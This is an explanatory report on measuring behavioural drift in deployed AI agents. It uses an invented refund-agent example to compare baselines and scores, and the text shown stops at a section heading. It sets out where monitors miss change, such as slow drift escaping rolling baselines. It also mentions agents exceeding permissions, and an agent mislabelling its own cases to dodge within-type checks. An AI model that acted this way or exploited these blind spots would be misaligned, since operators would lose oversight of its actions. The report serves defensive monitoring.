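# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI agents: how composite scores are built and when they mislead operators

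## What behavioural drift is and what operators want from a drift score

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as searching a database or issuing a payment. Behavioural drift is a lasting difference between how the agent acts now and the behaviour its operator accepted earlier, usually at approval. A drift score expresses that difference as a number. Operators compute one because they approve an agent once and then run it for months, during which its actions can change even if no one in the organisation has modified it.

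Drift can do more harm as agents move from reading information to taking actions. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that the share of "action" tools, which let an agent edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Testing before release covers only part of the risk. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue for measuring systems after deployment too, because most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings and an AI system may behave differently on the same input from one run to the next.

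### Agents, traces, baselines and windows

There is no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own processes and tool use. Tool use is the part that matters for monitoring, because it leaves a record. A tool is a function that the model can invoke by outputting a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments. A call to a refund tool, for instance, might include an order number and an amount.

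An agent can change while its model stays the same, because the model is only one part of the agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" for the part that interprets, reasons and selects actions, and includes the memory, the tools and the loop that connects them as other parts of the agent.

The numbers from here on come from an invented case. An online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund, or escalate, which means handing the decision to a human. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds that the courier delivered it two days ago, and refunds the money. A session is one such run, from request to end. A trace is the ordered record of what the agent received, called and returned during the session.

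A baseline is the record or description of accepted behaviour that the operator compares with later behaviour. The shop counts the agent's actions over a period whose results it was content with, though choosing that period well can be difficult. It finds that 50% of the actions were order look-ups, 25% were refunds and 25% were escalations to a human. The shop also needs a window, which is the stretch of recent sessions or actions that goes into a measurement. In a window of 200 actions, the baseline shares would give 100 look-ups, 50 refunds and 50 escalations.

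Real windows will rarely match those figures exactly, because a language model picks its words partly at random. An agent does this at every step of its reasoning, so identical prompts can lead to different sequences of actions (Narayanan and Nagaraj, *Recursive Governance*, 2026). A perfectly steady agent can have 55 refunds in one window and 46 in the next, which is why the definition of drift includes the word "lasting". Confusingly, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this run-to-run variation "baseline behavioural drift" and uses "behavioural drift" for progressive change over time. Its practical point still applies under either definition, since nobody can tell a real change from noise until someone has measured the ordinary variation.

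### What drift is a difference from

Much of the confusion about drift arises because writers compare the agent with different things. In this report, drift means a change from the agent's own accepted behaviour, whether the agent becomes better, worse or neither.

Other definitions treat drift as decline, so they settle in advance whether an agent that has drifted has become worse. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines it as "progressive degradation" of behaviour, decision quality and coordination between agents. But some of the measurements in Rath's index can detect only that behaviour has changed. One of them is a statistic on how often the agent calls each tool, and it moves just as far when the agent finds a better way of working as when it finds a worse one. Rath reports that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. However, the workflows were simulated and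 the simulation's parameters supplied the ground truth, so these figures cannot establish that a real agent is worse because its behaviour has changed.

Two other papers use "drift" to mean departure from a standard other than the agent's past behaviour. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) treats drift as a kind of mistake within a single run, in which the agent strays from its task and a recovery procedure searches back through the trace for the point where it began to stray. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the agent's actions with its authority. Both are worth detecting, but an agent can fail in either way from its first day in service. If the refund agent has always paid out more than its limit allows, it has zero drift relative to its past behaviour even though it breaks a rule every day.

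Rules therefore need a separate check, which does not require a baseline. The agent may never break a hard rule, such as a ban on refunding more than the customer paid. It may break a soft rule if it recovers soon. For example, it should look up an order before doing anything else, but may do so a step late.

Three more related concepts come from the older practice of monitoring machine-learning systems. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that operators who confuse them will fix the wrong thing. The refund agent example shows how this happens.

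Data drift is a change in the inputs. Suppose that half of the agent's actions concern damaged goods and half concern customers who changed their minds, and that refunds make up 40% of actions in the damaged-goods cases and 10% in the others. Refunds therefore make up 25% of all actions, the baseline share. If a courier then starts dropping parcels and damaged goods come to account for 80% of actions, the overall refund share rises to 34%, even though the agent handles each kind of case as it did before. A score built on action shares will rise because those shares have moved away from the baseline.

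Concept drift is a change in the correct response to the same input. Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60. The agent used to be right to pass a request made on day 45 to a human, but now it should give a refund. If it keeps passing these requests to a human, its response is wrong even though its behaviour has not drifted.

A fall in quality, which AWS calls performance drift, is also different from behavioural drift. The refund agent could hold its shares at 50, 25 and 25 while paying the wrong customers. Behaviour can also change with no loss of ability, as *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found when it compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models on code that contained tests. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the test functions from Rust code, whereas Opus 4.6 kept all 28, although all four models could write correct Rust. Among the smaller Haiku models,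 version 3 kept every test of one type in Python, version 3.5 kept none, and version 4.5 kept them all again. A score that compared each Haiku version with the one before would have jumped by the same amount when the tests disappeared as when they came back.

### What changes an agent that nobody rewrote

An obvious possible cause of drift is a new model version. Most operators rent their model from a provider, and Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that an agent validated yesterday may run on materially different weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) today, even if the operator has changed nothing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how far nine providers let customers see such changes. All nine offered model names with a date or other version label, but only five documented a name that customers can pin to one fixed version. Only two published a central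 list showing which version each general name currently stands for. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" without interruption since May 2024, while the model behind that name has gone through several versions.

Pinning helps, but an agent's behaviour can still change. Abraham and Bucknall note that a provider can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters, document retrieval, tool access or request routing around the model. Pinned versions are also retired, usually twelve to eighteen months after general release according to *AI Assurance* (2026), which warns that a successor may interpret the same prompt differently or apply safety constraints more aggressively. In the shop, the agent could then start escalating requests it used to settle.

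Evidence of a silent change is often thin. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests that the provider's infrastructure may have changed. That may be right, but the trial was small and manual, and ordinary run-to-run variation would also occasionally produce a single failure.

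Drift can also come from changes within the operator's own organisation. A colleague may edit the prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives in every session, without going through the procedure for approving changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj count this among the ways an agent's purpose can shift with no recorded change of model. If someone alters the shop's look-up tool so that it stops returning delivery dates, an agent that needs the date may look twice or escalate. A change in the mix of users can have an effect too, as the courier example showed.

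Stored memory is the least visible of these causes. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with notes about a user's private life. Some notes were neutral, while others revealed a trait, such as impatience or thrift, that had no bearing on the task. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels should not lead an agent to choose a "quick" validation over a "comprehensive" one before a large merge of product data. The team measured the share of critical arguments in each tool call that moved from the value chosen without memory towards a worse one. Across the models, this share ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes and from 0.38 to 0.83 with notes that revealed an irrelevant trait.

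Those are worst-case figures, because the team refined its 105 scenarios over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible. When they reassigned the notes to other scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. How often this happens in ordinary service is unknown. Still, the experiment shows that the refund agent's baseline can miss this kind of drift, because the notes change the arguments of a call and can leave the choice of tool unchanged. The agent could issue exactly as many refunds as before, each for a larger sum, and its three shares would stay at 50, 25 and 25.

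### What the operator wants to decide

A drift score is useful only if it helps someone choose what to do. The shop can leave the agent running, have a person read its traces, restrict it (for instance, by requiring human approval for refunds above a certain sum), or stop it and send every request to staff. The later options protect the shop better but cost more.

Operators can't realistically examine everything an agent does in detail. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank that logged every step of every agent would face impractical costs, and that even after an automated system flags a case, an expert reviewer still has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible. They cite Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen a model's outputs for policy breaches. Anthropic cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier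 analysis for the small share that looked risky. Operators hope a drift score will work similarly, as a light measurement on every window that helps them decide where to direct human attention.

Software records a trace of each session. The operator chooses a baseline and computes several component measures on the latest window, each covering one aspect of behaviour, such as how often the agent calls each tool. A formula rescales these measures, weights them and combines them into one number, the composite score. If the score passes a set threshold, an alarm goes off, someone reads the traces behind it, and the operator picks one of the four options.

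A drift alarm can be false or late. A false alarm goes off when nothing that matters to the operator has changed, and staff who see many false alarms stop checking them. The detection delay is the number of actions or sessions between the start of a change and the alarm. A long delay leaves time for an incident, an event in which the agent's action causes harm. A quicker alarm might have left only a near miss, in which the action could have caused harm but did not.

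Even when an alarm is prompt and the change is real, the operator still has to decide what to do next. AWS advises sending performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review and security-relevant ones to immediate escalation. This is sensible if the operator already knows which kind of anomaly it has. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

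Detecting a change in an agent's behaviour does not show whether the change is a problem. *DriftGuard* (2026), which studies agents whose memory has altered their behaviour, measures action drift (a different tool, different arguments or a different order of execution) separately from outcome drift (the effect on security and on the task), because a changed action may have no important consequences. Richard and colleagues describe a military planning system that reorders its priorities, which it may have done because new intelligence came in or because it misread the commander's intent. The two cases look identical from outside.

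The refund agent's operator can be in the same position. Suppose the latest window shows 50% look-ups, 35% refunds and 15% escalations. The agent now issues refunds more often and escalates to a human less often, and a score built on those shares will reflect the shift. The courier may be dropping parcels again, or the agent may have begun to approve claims that it used to hand over. The operator needs to know the direction of drift, meaning whether the change makes harmful action more or less likely.

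## Choosing the baseline

To say that refunds rose from 25% to 35% of the refund agent's actions, the shop needs logs of what the agent did earlier and a reason to accept that behaviour as a point of comparison. The reason depends on whether the shop's baseline is a fixed early period, a rolling recent period or a written specification of the agent's role. The choice of baseline can determine whether an alarm goes off.

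### What to log

With only a list of tool calls, the shop could compute its three shares and little else. The fields below allow many more comparisons. The middle column shows example entries for the session about the cracked kettle.

| Field | Cracked-kettle session | What a later comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Look-up, refund | A shift from escalating to refunding |
| Arguments | Order number, £38 | Larger refunds at an unchanged refund share |
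| Order of calls | Look-up came first | Refunds that precede the look-up |
| Outcome | Payment reached the right customer | More payments to the wrong customer |
| Refusals and escalations | None | Requests that the agent turns down or hands over more often |
| Task | Damaged goods | A change in one kind of case only |
| Permissions in force | Refunds up to £100 without approval | Whether a new limit explains the change |
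| Versions | Labels for model, prompt and tools | Which update came before the change |

Refusals are easy to miss in a list of tool calls. If the agent looks up an order and then tells the customer that no refund is due, the list contains a single look-up, just as it would if the customer had closed the chat at that point. The shop therefore has to keep the agent's replies as well as its calls.

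Permissions belong in the log because the operator can change them without changing the agent. Suppose the agent can refund up to £100 without approval, and the shop lowers that limit to £50. Escalations will probably rise the next day, and if the log doesn't record the limit, the rise will look like a change in the agent. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* makes the broader point that, to assess an agent's activity, a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the assignment.

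If the agent has memory, the shop should also log which stored notes it read in each session. Richard and colleagues argue that a baseline should depend on the agent's accumulated state as well as on the class of scenario, and Dabas and colleagues found that irrelevant notes can change the arguments of a call.

Version labels help the operator match a change in behaviour with a change in the system. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* explains that a live agent can come to differ from the tested one, for example, when someone adjusts a setting by hand, switches a safety filter during an incident, or never undoes an experiment. AWS recommends keeping prompts, safety settings, tool permissions and decision boundaries in a store that records every version, and requiring approval for changes to the live system. It also advises operators to take scheduled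 snapshots of the configuration and compare them, because small edits can accumulate over months. These measures won't catch a provider's unannounced update, for which the operator can record only the model name it requested and any version label the provider returned.

Many organisations seem to lack such records. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor. Only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome across all their agents. More than six in ten thought that manually reconstructing one agent's actions from the day before would take hours or days. These organisations can still write down what an agent should do, but they have few records of past behaviour to compare its current behaviour with.

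### A fixed early period

The simplest baseline is a period early in deployment that the operator examines, accepts and then keeps fixed. AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of measurements, including how often the agent selects each tool, escalates and completes its task, and how many rounds of reasoning it goes through.

A two-week baseline is long enough to include the difference between weekdays and weekends, but not the returns that follow Christmas. Shorter baselines also capture too few rare actions. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a paper on measuring how far agents deviate from the behaviour their operators admitted, simulates an agent for 300 steps and builds its baseline from 50 early ones. Each of those steps has a 5% chance of a risky action, so the baseline will contain two or three on average, which is too few to establish how often the agent normally takes risks.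 Rath's index starts from only 20 interactions.

A fixed baseline reveals cumulative change well. Even if the agent drifts slowly, the gap between its current behaviour and its behaviour in the accepted baseline period keeps growing. The gap stays visible until the agent returns to its earlier behaviour or the operator replaces the baseline.

A fixed baseline also keeps flagging legitimate changes. Suppose the shop extends its returns period, as in the earlier example, but this time updates the agent's prompt to match. The agent will correctly refund more requests, and every window from then on will differ from the old baseline. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". Staff will learn to ignore the alarm, even when the agent has a real problem.

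The operator should therefore renew a fixed baseline after each approved change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the shop's policy. Someone has to examine the new baseline period before accepting it, as with the first. The old baselines are also worth keeping, because five small approved changes can add up to an agent that nobody would have approved in one step, and only a comparison with the first baseline will show this.

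### A rolling recent period

A rolling baseline uses the most recent data, so it moves forward as the agent works. AWS recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. Its monitoring service, CloudWatch, can update the expected range automatically.

Some designs use a much shorter memory. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a system of rules for agents that belong to different owners and trade with one another, with the rules recorded on a public blockchain. One component compares each agent with its own last 20 completed tasks. It works on the text of the agent's outputs, not on tool shares:

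1. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, converts each output into 3,072 numbers.
2. The component averages the lists from the last 20 tasks and measures how far the current output lies from that average.
3. It divides this distance by the usual spread. If the result exceeds 2, and a second embedding model from another company agrees, the system freezes the agent until a human has reviewed the case.

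The component starts scoring an agent only after the agent has completed five tasks, so it does not check a new agent's work before then. Ruan and Zhang also require recalibration whenever the embedding model changes, because the new model's numbers would not be comparable with the old ones. Their experiments were still in progress when they published, so there are no results yet on how often the component freezes agents wrongly or fails to freeze them when it should.

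A rolling baseline suits sudden changes. Richard and colleagues cite work by Shukla (2025) in which adaptive behavioural monitors of this kind detected drift faster than static thresholds did. The work covered goal drift, safety violations, trust shocks and cost spikes, and at least the last two are abrupt. A rolling baseline is less suited to slow changes, as the example of the refund agent can show.

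Suppose the refund share has been steady at 25% and then rises by one percentage point a week. The shop compares each week with the mean of the previous four weeks and with the fixed baseline of 25%.

| Week of the rise | Refund share | Mean of previous four weeks | Gap from rolling baseline | Gap from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 26.5% | 2.5 points | 4 points |
| 8 | 33% | 30.5% | 2.5 points | 8 points |
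| 12 | 37% | 34.5% | 2.5 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 45% | 42.5% | 2.5 points | 20 points |

If the shop sets the alarm to go off at a gap of 5 points, the fixed baseline triggers it in week 5, but the rolling baseline never does, even though refunds have gone from a quarter of the agent's actions to nearly half. In general, if a measurement rises by *s* points a week and the baseline is the mean of the previous *k* weeks, the gap settles at *s*(*k* + 1)/2. A twelve-week baseline would raise the gap to 6.5 points and trigger the alarm, but it would still miss a rise of half a point a week.

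AWS rightly criticises static alerts for missing gradual drift that is large in total but never crosses a single threshold. A rolling baseline can miss the same drift, and AWS's advice to keep updating the baseline makes this more likely. The risk is greater when the baseline covers only 20 tasks, because an agent that completes 100 tasks a day would replace the whole baseline five times a day. Ruan and Zhang add two fixed limits, 40 tool calls and 120 messages per task, but an agent could change a great deal without reaching either.

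Rolling baselines also absorb sudden changes. If the refund share jumps from 25% to 35% and stays there, the gap is 10 points in the first week, then 7.5, 5 and 2.5 in the next three, and zero after that. An operator who was slow to investigate might conclude that the problem had gone away. If the share then returned to 25%, the drop would trigger an alarm even though the agent had recovered.

A rolling baseline is appealing because it updates automatically, but this means the agent's recent behaviour becomes the standard without anyone approving it. The shop would do better to use both a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one, updated only when a person approves it, to detect slow ones.

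### A written specification

The operator can also compare the agent with a description of its job. For Praxen, an open-source tool sponsored by the security company Exabeam, the operator writes this description in a document called a Worker Remit. Praxen then compares it with the agent's source code, live settings, logs and any other available evidence.

Praxen's *WORKER REMIT template* covers the agent's mission, the work it should never do, its permitted data and contacts, and which tools are allowed, allowed with approval, or forbidden. It also covers which actions need a human's approval and when to halt the agent, alert the operator or only log an event. Every rule must be testable. "Alert if something suspicious happens" is too vague, but a rule to alert the operator whenever the agent writes to an address outside its contact list is acceptable. Similarly, the refund agent would need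 a rule such as "escalate any refund above £100" instead of "be careful with large refunds".

Operators can compare an agent with a specification without any past data, so they can detect a fault on its first day. They can also detect when an agent fails to adopt a new rule, which the other two baselines miss. When the shop extended its returns period to 60 days, an agent that kept escalating requests made on day 45 showed no behavioural drift. If the shop updates the specification, those escalations count as departures from it.

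A specification leaves out changes in behaviour that stay within the rules. *From Admission to Invariants* proves this by taking two traces that contain only permitted actions, one from the time of approval and one from much later, and replacing a growing portion of the first with the second. Every mixture still contains only permitted actions, but the distance from the approved behaviour moves continuously from zero to the full difference between the traces. The refund agent could likewise go from 25% refunds to 45% with every payment below £100.

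The operator can narrow this gap by writing expected quantities into the document. Praxen's template has a section called "Known Good Baseline", with entries for the usual tools, outgoing connections, and number and length of sessions. The shop could add that refunds normally make up 20% to 30% of actions. But that figure would have to come from observation, so this part of the specification is a fixed baseline and goes out of date as other fixed baselines do.

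The document needs updating whenever the agent's role, permissions or rules change. The template has fields for the version, the date and the person who made the update, so a reviewer can see whether the document is older than the policy it describes.

Help Net Security's *Praxen* explains that teams run the tool before deployment and on each release, rather than using it to monitor drift continuously, and that Exabeam offers monitoring of live agents as a separate product. An AI coding agent carries out Praxen's analysis, so two runs on the same evidence can produce different findings. Steve Wilson of Exabeam says the major findings are highly stable, but for formal comparisons he recommends doing several runs and reporting the median and range. This is sensible because an operator who compared a single run from each of two releases could mistake variation in Praxen's analysis for a change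 in the agent being tested.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A well-chosen period can still mislead if the agent now receives different work. The earlier example of the careless courier, in which damaged goods went from half of the agent's actions to 80%, gives these counts in two windows of 200 actions:

| Type of case | Refunds in baseline window | Refunds in recent window |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 40 of 100 (40%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
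| Changed mind | 10 of 100 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All | 50 of 200 (25%) | 68 of 200 (34%) |

The two rows above the bottom one show that the agent has not become more generous, despite the rise in the bottom row. The shop can avoid this error by comparing recent damaged-goods cases with earlier damaged-goods cases, and recent changes of mind with earlier changes of mind. Richard and colleagues likewise recommend making the baseline conditional on the class of scenario. If the shop wants a single figure, it can weight the recent shares by the old mix of cases. Half of 40% plus half of 10% is 25%, so the apparent rise disappears.

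A change in the mix of actions can also hide drift. Suppose the courier improves and damaged goods fall to 40 of the 200 actions, and 16 of those 40 are refunds. Meanwhile the agent starts to approve doubtful claims and issues 34 refunds in the 160 actions about changes of mind, which raises its refund share there from 10% to about 21%. The total is 50 refunds in 200 actions, so the overall share is still 25%.

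The repair leaves smaller samples. In the full window of 200 actions, one extra refund moves the share by half a point. Among the 40 actions about changes of mind in the table, it moves the share by 2.5 points, so chance will produce larger swings. If that type makes up a fifth of the work, the shop has to wait for 1,000 actions to collect 200 of them, five times as long as before. With ten equally common types, it would need 2,000. Weighting by the old mix doesn't solve this problem, because those 40 actions then carry half the weight in the resulting figure.

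A small operator should therefore use a few broad types and separate only those in which the agent's accepted behaviour clearly differs. If the agent labels its own cases, it may start to call doubtful claims "damaged goods", and comparisons within types will be unreliable. The reason the customer selects on the returns form is a safer label, though customers can misreport too.

Operators should still monitor the mix of tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) simulates twelve users, each with their own mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks. In one of its attacks, tasks from a very different user's mix become steadily more common from 40% of the way through a session. A monitor that compared calls only within each type of task would miss this sign that someone else may be directing the agent. The refund shop also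 has reason to measure the mix separately, because a surge in damaged-goods claims might come from a bad courier or from fraudsters who have learned which claims the agent pays.

### When the baseline itself is bad

An operator who compares an agent with its past behaviour assumes that the past behaviour was acceptable. Suppose the refund agent has skipped the order look-up in 8% of its refund sessions since its first day. If the shop uses the first month as its baseline, 8% will count as normal. A later window with the same rate will show no drift, and if an update fixes the fault, the drift score will rise because the agent has improved.

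This is probably common. In the Salt Labs survey, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action in the past twelve months. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. That study was commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents. Neither survey measures how often an individual agent misbehaves, but the results make it unsafe to assume that an ordinary month of service is free of misbehaviour. An agent that was malicious from the start would be even harder to catch this way, and Ruan and Zhang say their design does not guarantee that malice will be detected before deployment.

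The shop can reduce the risk by checking the proposed period against its written rules before adopting it. Software can test every session for a missing look-up or a refund above the limit, but a person has to judge whether a refund was reasonable. If 1% of sessions contain a serious error of judgement, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Reading about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

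Security teams report trouble establishing a baseline for agents. For a November 2026 report, Abnormal AI, which sells security software based on behavioural monitoring, surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. On a separate question about how effectively they establish it, 46% rated themselves "not at all effective", according to Abnormal AI, and about two in five called their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security, so few gave an answer in between.

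These percentages are self-assessments published by a company that benefits if readers think the problem is hard, so the exact figures deserve little weight. IT Brew contrasts them with another result, in which 87% of teams said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation, but that question covered users and systems in general, which weakens the contrast. Only about half of respondents had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

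Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies had put agents into service before the controls existed and now had to go back. Their "early period" has already passed without anyone examining it. She advises organisations to list all their agents and give each an owner who defines what is normal. In the shop, that owner would decide which month to accept, read the sample of sessions and approve each renewal.

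## Measuring one kind of change at a time

After the shop accepts a baseline, it has to turn the difference between two sets of traces into a number. The component measures can use the agent's tool calls, the order of those calls, their arguments, the text the agent writes, the rules it breaks, or how often it hands work to people and needs correcting.

The main example is a week in which the refund agent's behaviour changed. Look-ups stayed at 50% of actions, refunds fell from 25% to 10%, and escalations rose from 25% to 40%. At the new rates, a window of 200 actions contains 100 look-ups, 20 refunds and 80 escalations.

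### Shares of tool calls

A common way to compare two sets of shares is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *From Admission to Invariants* uses it, and so do Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, who compare a sliding window of recent actions with a reference session in which the agent kept its rules. It needs only the share of each action in the baseline, *p*, and in the recent window, *q*. The calculation has four steps:

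1. For each action, average *p* and *q* to get a midpoint, *m*.
2. For each action, multiply *p* by log₂(*p*/*m*), then add up the results. The sum shows how far the baseline lies from the midpoint.
3. Do the same with *q* in place of *p*.
4. Average the two sums.

The divergence is ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*), where Σ sums over all actions. It is measured in bits because the logarithms are base 2, and it ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two windows have no action in common.

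Look-ups contribute nothing because their share did not change in the changed week. For the baseline, refunds give 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.175) = 0.129 and escalations give 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.325) = −0.095, totalling 0.034. For the changed week, refunds give 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.175) = −0.081 and escalations give 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.325) = 0.120, totalling 0.039. The average of the two sums is about 0.037 bits.

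The population stability index takes the same inputs. Lenders use it to check whether today's applicants resemble the people whose data they used to build a credit score. For each action, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds the results: Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*). Refunds give −0.15 × ln(0.10/0.25) = 0.137, escalations give 0.15 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.071, and the total is about 0.208.

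| Action | Baseline share | Changed week | Midpoint | Part of the divergence (bits) | Part of the stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.137 |
| Escalation | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.071 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.208 |

Refunds and escalations both moved by 15 points, but refunds account for about two thirds of each total because the formulas use ratios. Refunds fell by a factor of 2.5, while escalations rose by a factor of only 1.6.

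Neither measure shows which action gained share. In the stability index, an action that loses share has a negative change and a negative logarithm, so their product is positive, as it is for a gain. In the divergence, an action's two terms add up to a positive number unless its share stayed the same. Neither formula uses the actions' names, so the shop would get the same 0.037 and 0.208 if refunds had risen to 40% and escalations had fallen to 10%.

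The two totals describe one change on different scales, so a reader can't conclude that 0.208 is the more alarming result. Even "Jensen-Shannon" can refer to several numbers. With natural logarithms, the changed week comes to 0.025 instead of 0.037. Some software returns the square root of 0.037, which is 0.19. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the square root is a true distance in the mathematical sense. An operator who switched software without checking this could see the drift measure rise fivefold from the switch alone.

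Rath uses a third option for tool shares, the chi-squared statistic. For each action, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. The changed week has 20 refunds and 80 escalations, where 50 of each would be expected from the baseline, so the statistic is 30²/50 + 30²/50 = 36. Unlike the other two, this statistic grows with the amount of data. The same shares in a window of 400 actions would give 144, so the operator has to keep the window the same size or allow for the difference.

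The stability index handles new actions poorly. If the agent starts offering discount codes, which it never did before, and they make up 5% of its actions, the index would divide by a baseline share of zero. The usual fix is to replace zero with a small number, but the index then depends on the number chosen. The discount codes add 0.19 to the index with a substitute share of 0.1%, and 0.31 with 0.01%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because the midpoint is never zero for an action that occurs in either window. The codes would add half their share, or 0.025 bits, to the divergence.

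Under that rule of one half, a rare action gets little weight. If an agent that has never deleted a customer's record does so once in 200 actions, the deletion adds 0.0025 bits, about a fifteenth of what the changed week produced. No measure of shares reliably catches a single serious act. These measures also miss every change that leaves the shares the same, including larger refunds, refunds to the wrong person and refunds issued before the look-up.

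### Order of calls

To detect a refund made before the look-up, the shop needs a measure that accounts for the order of calls in each session. The usual one is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a number between 0 and 1.

| Baseline session | Recent session | Edits | Edit distance after division |
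|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up, refund | Look-up, look-up, refund | 1 | 0.33 |
| Look-up, refund | Look-up, escalation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Look-up, refund | Refund, look-up | 2 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the agent issued the refund before it looked up the order. The two sessions contain the same calls, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero, but their edit distance is at its maximum. In longer sessions, edit distance is a poorer guide to how much a change matters. If the agent swaps the look-up and the refund in a ten-call session, the distance is only 0.20. If it instead adds three needless look-ups, the distance is 3/13, or 0.23.

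The operator also has to choose which sessions to compare, because different requests can legitimately require different steps. The cleanest comparison is between runs on the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used such runs to measure how much an unchanged agent varies. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. The tasks were GAIA's 165 questions, which require web browsing, code and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks that other researchers had found to contain errors. For models that allow it, the team switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice.

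Rabanser and colleagues scored every pair of runs in two ways. One score was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the runs' mixes of actions, and the other was 1 minus the edit distance between their action sequences. Agents scored substantially higher on the first. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern, because agents reliably choose similar kinds of action but vary the order.

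On the airline tasks, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) gives Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.825 for the mix of actions and 0.705 for their order. It gives the earlier Claude 3 Haiku 0.760 and 0.613. Both models date from 2024, but Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency has improved little in newer models and that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This result follows partly from the formulas. If two runs contain different calls, turning one into the other requires edits, so a change in the mix of calls also raises the edit distance. Reordering the calls raises only the edit distance. As Rabanser and colleagues define the two scores, the score for order can never be higher than the score for mix, so only the size of the gap is evidence about agents.

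An order score of 0.705 means that two runs of the same agent on the same task were about 0.3 apart on average. If the shop's refund agent varies as much, an edit distance of 0.3 between this month's runs and last month's is not evidence of drift. The shop should first measure the distance between pairs of runs from the baseline period, then look for a clear increase over it. It could do this by saving a few dozen typical requests and running them regularly against a copy of its systems that cannot pay anyone.

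Saved requests would also show how consistent the agent's results are. Rabanser and colleagues give each task an outcome score of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. All 15 models scored low, which means that agents often failed at tasks they had completed in other runs. A failure on one saved request is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

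If the shop cares mainly about one feature of the order of steps, it can measure that feature directly. The share of refund sessions in which the payment came before the look-up is easier to interpret than an average edit distance, and a harmless second look-up cannot affect it.

### Argument values

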